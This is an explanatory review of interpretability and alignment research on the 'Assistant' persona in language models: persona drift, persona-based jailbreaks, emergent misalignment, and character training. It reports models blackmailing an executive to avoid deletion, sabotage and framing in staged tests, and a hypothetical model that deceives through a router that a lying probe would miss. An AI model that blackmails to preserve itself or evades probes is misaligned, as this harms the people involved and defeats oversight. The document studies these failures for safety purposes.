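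The axis shows how far the model has moved from its default Assistant character but little about the values of the character it has moved to. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. Across all the roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with later harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

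Ordinary conversations can also move a model along the axis. Simulated users who discussed emotional problems or AI self-awareness drew all three models away from the Assistant, while coding questions kept them near it. To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for how far a state $h$ must extend along the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min\big(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0\big)$$

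If the state extends 3 units and $\tau$ is 5, the rule adds 2 units. If the state extends more than 5 units, the rule leaves it unchanged. Applying the rule to a block of layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best settings using those same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. It still suggests that much of these models' good behavior depends on staying in the assistant persona.

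### The axis in base models

Gemma 2 27B has a public base version, so Lu and colleagues could repeat the analysis on it. They ran the base model on the chat model's answers, recorded its internal states and recomputed the role vectors. The main components were nearly identical to the chat model's. They conclude that the main differences between characters probably existed before chat tuning.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models processed the same text. A pirate's answers differ from a consultant's in vocabulary, tone and subject, and any good language model has to represent those differences. The result shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in a similar way, but not that an assistant written by the base model itself would be at the extreme end of the axis.

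Steering is a more direct test. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models' states. The base models continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each steering strength. With the axis added, they wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

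Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds the idea of being an AI. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because people write the opening "My job is to" far more often than chatbots do. Also, if Gemma 2's pretraining data included ChatGPT transcripts, the base model had already been trained on text from an assistant that called itself an AI.

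The test also has the same weakness as moving a refusal direction between models. If tuning added something to the axis that the base model's later layers cannot use, steering the base model would reveal only the part that existed before tuning.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, made this picture into a general theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one can predict what a chat model will do by asking what the Assistant would do. They do not claim the idea as their own, since others had described language models as simulators of characters since at least 2022.

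In the theory's strictest form, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a possible character and $D$ is a set of prompts $x$ with answers $y$, then

$$P(c\mid D)\;\propto\;P(c)\prod_{(x,y)\in D}P(y\mid x,c)$$

Training makes a character more probable if that character would have given the answers in the training data. This resembles the exact solution of the preference objective, but it updates the probabilities of characters instead of single answers. Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the conversation can still shift the model from one to another. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form of this view somewhat too strong and accept that post-training also teaches new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools.

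The persona selection model concerns whole characters, whereas the selection account of tuning, despite its similar name, concerns single features. Combining a therapist's patience with an engineer's precision in one Assistant might require new links between old concepts. This would count as reorganization but still fit the persona selection model.

Some of the evidence is behavioral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained people's craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, which is a cliché of stories about dangerous AI and very unlikely to have been rewarded in post-training. Other evidence comes from inside the models. Features that respond to sarcastic or secretive people in pretraining text also make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers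 strengthen them. Marks and colleagues warn that this internal evidence may be biased, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned in post-training.

The theory is also hard to refute, because it takes human-like behavior as support but can explain away unhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model's limited ability to portray the character, much as a novelist who is bad at arithmetic will write a mathematician who makes errors. This explanation is reasonable for any single mistake, but a theory that can accommodate such mistakes needs to make risky predictions elsewhere.

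### How narrow training selects a bad character

The best candidate for such a prediction is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior beyond the narrow subject of the training. Models trained to put security flaws into code, for example, have then expressed a wish to harm people. Under the persona selection model, this happens because someone who puts security flaws into code is more likely to express such a wish.

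The formula shows how this could work. Suppose there are only three possible characters, with these invented probabilities:

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of inserting a flaw in an answer | After one flawed answer | After five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Competent and honest | 94% | 1% | 28% | Almost 0% |
| Careless | 5% | 30% | 45% | 2% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 27% | 98% |

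A single flawed answer suggests a careless character, but malice becomes the likelier explanation after five in a row. This inference depends on how often each character would give flawed answers, which nobody has measured. If the malicious character hid a flaw in only 10% of its answers to avoid detection, the careless character would be much more likely. The theory could also have explained the result if training on flawed code had produced an Assistant that was merely careless.

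Real models also change less than this arithmetic predicts. Loos and Eberle's model trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers to only a small share of unrelated questions. Either training is a much weaker update than the formula predicts, or the selected character is harmful only occasionally.

Another case is harder to explain after the fact, whichever way it turned out. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names and a count of 38 states have little in common except that the same people would have used both.

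As Marks and colleagues report, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They found latents for misaligned personas that became more active after harmful training in a narrow domain. The latent that most strongly controlled the misbehavior, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Steering with it made the misbehavior stronger or weaker.

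This is good evidence for selection, because the same latent responds to villains in pretraining text and drives the new behavior. But GPT-4o was already a chat model, and the training was narrow. The finding shows that a little training can move a model from the Assistant to another character. It does not establish that the much longer chat tuning created the Assistant in the same way.

How far a bad character spreads also depends on which layers the training changes. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them in others. The share of bad answers in the new subject, $p_{\text{new}}$, followed from the share in the training subject, $p_{\text{train}}$:

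$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The slope $\beta$ from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when training changed only the bottom three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the top three. If $\alpha$ were −1 in both cases, a model with 84% unsafe medical answers would give about 36% unsafe do-it-yourself answers after the bottom-layer training and about 26% after the top-layer training.

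Training a model on the same bad advice can produce something closer to a changed character or to a narrow habit, depending on which layers the researchers train. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

### Whether anything outside the character has goals

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chat model does. On one view, the model itself has alien goals and only plays the Assistant. A popular drawing shows it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system running a simulation in which only the characters have goals. A third possibility is that the model contains a simple router that learns in post-training to switch between characters in whatever way earns reward.

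The router matters because it could let a model deceive people even when none of the characters it simulates is lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn a router that switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob does not know the answer, so a probe for lying might not detect the deception.

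One of their experiments tests whether the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's turn. They wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide between a simple probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and a harmful task, which it dislikes. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across fifty versions of the test, the post-trained model consistently favored the preferred task, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

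Post-training had therefore changed what the model predicts even when someone else is speaking. On the shoggoth view, this is because the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. But the Assistant's traits may instead have carried over to other speakers, or the model may now predict conversations that go well for the Assistant. Giving the harmful task to a third person would help separate these explanations. If the model then no longer favored one side of the coin, the original preference would concern what happens to the Assistant rather than harm in general.

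Outside conversations, chat models mostly behave like base models. Without the chat template, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a data file and completed the file. This is evidence against a hidden agent that pursues its own goals everywhere, but it doesn't rule out one that acts only in rare situations.

Heavy reinforcement learning is the most serious challenge to the theory. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without any character to draw on. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect chat models to be different: post-training may add little that is new, and adapting an existing character may be the easiest way to earn the reward.

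Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the first reason weakens as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. The second holds only while the reward favors things a recognizable person would do. If the reward depends only on whether code runs, for example, training can strengthen any habit that produces running code, even one no recognizable person would have. Their impression is that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they did not measure this.

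### Emotion vectors before and after post-training

One of the few direct comparisons of a large commercial model with its base version also used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal states over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the directions along which the states varied most in emotionally neutral text.

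These vectors influence what the Assistant does. In one staged scenario, the Assistant learns that it faces deletion and that the executive responsible is having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 72% of runs when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, and in none when they strengthened "calm" by the same amount. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything.

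They then applied the same vectors to the base model and the post-trained model, just before the Assistant's answer. Post-training had raised the activation of the vectors for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and lowered it for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate. The Assistant had become more subdued but also less hostile. For example, when a user called it basically perfect, the base model wrote that it was flattered, while the post-trained model wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

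Much of the base model's pattern of emotion activations survived post-training. The two models' activations correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones, where the base model's pattern accounts for only about 45% of the variation in the post-trained model's. The change was nearly the same on both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the Assistant's general mood rather than teaching it a separate reaction to each difficult situation.

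The uniform shift is unlikely to be only an accident of where the researchers measured it. They took their measurements at the colon after the word "Assistant", where a chat model differs from its base model for many reasons, and any constant difference that overlapped with the emotion vectors would look like a change of mood. But the shift was larger in later layers, which are closer to the planned answer, and it matched the tone of what the models wrote.

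The study does not show whether tuning changed the emotion concepts themselves, because Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that each vector means the same thing in both models and did not compute separate vectors for the base model. Their results fit the selection account, but their method could not have detected whether tuning reorganized a concept such as guilt.

They also compared the models' preferences among 64 activities, from formatting data to helping someone commit fraud. The two models' preferences correlated highly, except that the post-trained model consistently ranked misaligned and unsafe activities lower. This is the most direct evidence of a change in values between the two models, and the change is fairly narrow.

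### A preference direction that other characters share

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the internal basis of such preferences in two chat models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The models repeatedly chose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000. From these choices the researchers gave each task a score, called its utility, and trained a linear probe to predict it from the internal state $x$ at the end of the prompt:

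$$\hat\mu=w\cdot x+b$$

The direction $w$ is the preference vector. Its predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

To check whether the probe had only learned which subjects the Assistant likes, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character and showed it harmful and harmless versions of the same tasks. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones for the ordinary Assistant, but 1.15 higher for the evil character. A probe trained on a separate text model's representations of the same conversations did not show this reversal, so the wording alone probably does not explain it. The direction seems to represent something like what is good from the current character's point of view.

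Steering confirmed this for Gemma. The researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Averaged across six prompted characters, the chance of choosing a given task was about 5% when they subtracted the vector from its tokens and about 95% when they added it. Although they had trained the vector only on the Assistant's choices, steering with it in open conversation could make the evil character more evil.

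The overlap between the characters is partial. The Assistant's probe predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of only 0.24, though this is higher than the −0.15 correlation between the two characters' actual preferences. In Qwen, steering had no comparable effect, and the probe failed almost completely on a version that was fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest the larger model may keep its characters' preferences more separate.

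They also looked for a common set of preferences underlying all the characters, as the shoggoth view might predict, and found no clear sign of one. This result doesn't support the shoggoth view, though a linear probe could easily miss a goal that affects choices only in unusual situations.

### What a role keeps from the Assistant

If the Assistant is one character among many, it should disappear when the model plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, with dictionaries at three depths. The model answered emotional messages as itself or as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. It also wrote stories about other characters.

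Latents for the Assistant's typical habits, such as offering help or comforting the user, were active in 82% of its own answers on average and in 57% of the role-play answers, but at most 2.2% of the time in the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role adds to the Assistant, while a story character lacks the Assistant's core.

Some of these habits are poor evidence, because a kind English teacher would also comfort someone who was upset. A latent for being an AI is more convincing, and one such latent was active in 47% to 99% of the answers for every role, including the dog. The contrast with stories is partly a result of the method. To find latents that distinguish the settings, the researchers discarded those that were about equally active in all of them, which would have removed any part of the Assistant also present in story writing.

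They also found two early latents that separate playing a character from talking about playing one. Weakening them made the model describe how it would perform a role instead of performing it. One was active in 4% of ordinary answers but in 23% of answers to users who expressed stress, and the Assistant then sometimes became theatrical. This may show in more detail the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations.

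Danilov and colleagues did not examine a base model. If none of these Assistant latents were active when a base model played the janitor or the dog, then chat tuning would have made the Assistant underlie every role, rather than just selecting it from a set of characters.

### New values or a selected character

Whether these results show changed values depends partly on whether values belong to the Assistant character or to the model as a whole. If they belong to the character, replacing a reckless default with a careful one changes the Assistant's values, even if every concept in the network stays the same. If they belong to the model, a new default is not enough, and the change should also appear when the model plays other characters or continues someone else's text.

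Much of the evidence suggests that post-training selects a character the model could already play. A prompt that assigns a harmful role brings back behavior that tuning had suppressed, and the evil character in Gemma ranks tasks quite differently than the Assistant does. The emotion results are also consistent with this, since the post-trained model used much the same range of emotions as the base model, with a different emphasis.

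But tuning also changed the models' behavior outside the Assistant character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the Assistant's preferred task even when writing the user's turn, and it would not continue dangerous instructions that appeared outside a conversation. Gemma kept some of the Assistant's habits when playing other roles. Tuning would not have had these effects if it had only replaced one character with another.

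One could test this directly by fitting a preference vector in a base model and in its chat version, for both a helpful character and a villain. If tuning had only selected a character, each character would rank tasks the same way in both models, and only the default character would change. If tuning had changed the model's values more generally, harmful tasks would fall in the villain's ranking too. If the base model's vector no longer worked in the chat model, that would suggest that tuning had reorganized the model's concept of a good option. Gilg and colleagues studied only chat models, and nobody has yet made this comparison.

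For some traits, there may also be no existing character to draw on. Marks and colleagues mention being comfortable with shutdown and working with many copies of oneself, which are rare in fiction and impossible for people. To give the Assistant such traits, developers have to build part of the character themselves.

### How far character training carries over

Training that changes a character should also change its behavior in situations unlike the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime when a fictional scenario gave it a reason to. They fine-tuned it on several kinds of data and measured how often it still did these things.

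| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---:|---:|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training only on examples of good conduct had surprisingly little effect, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, although in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehavior. This is as expected under the persona selection model, since thoughtful advice reveals more about a character than the fact that it did not blackmail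 anyone.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. After ordinary chat training, its blackmail rate was 19% instead of 65%. Improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning.

They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model's good behavior was partly tied to the Claude character. If post-training had changed the model's values regardless of character, the name should have made little difference.

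Training a model on documents about its character can also affect what it learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them on examples of good behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. For instance, a character might refuse to give a political opinion because it cares about fairness or because it wants to avoid trouble, and the documents can make one of these reasons more plausible.

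Other attempts have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI before post-training. The model became less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI did not differ substantially from those trained on documents about misaligned AI. Kutasov and colleagues report lasting improvements, but their models, documents and tests were all different, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results.

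Results from Anthropic's released models are also mixed. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the misconduct tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The theory does not easily explain this, because a model that inferred a single character from its training should apply that character everywhere. The theory can allow for a different Assistant in each context, but then it is less useful to developers for predicting which training will carry over.
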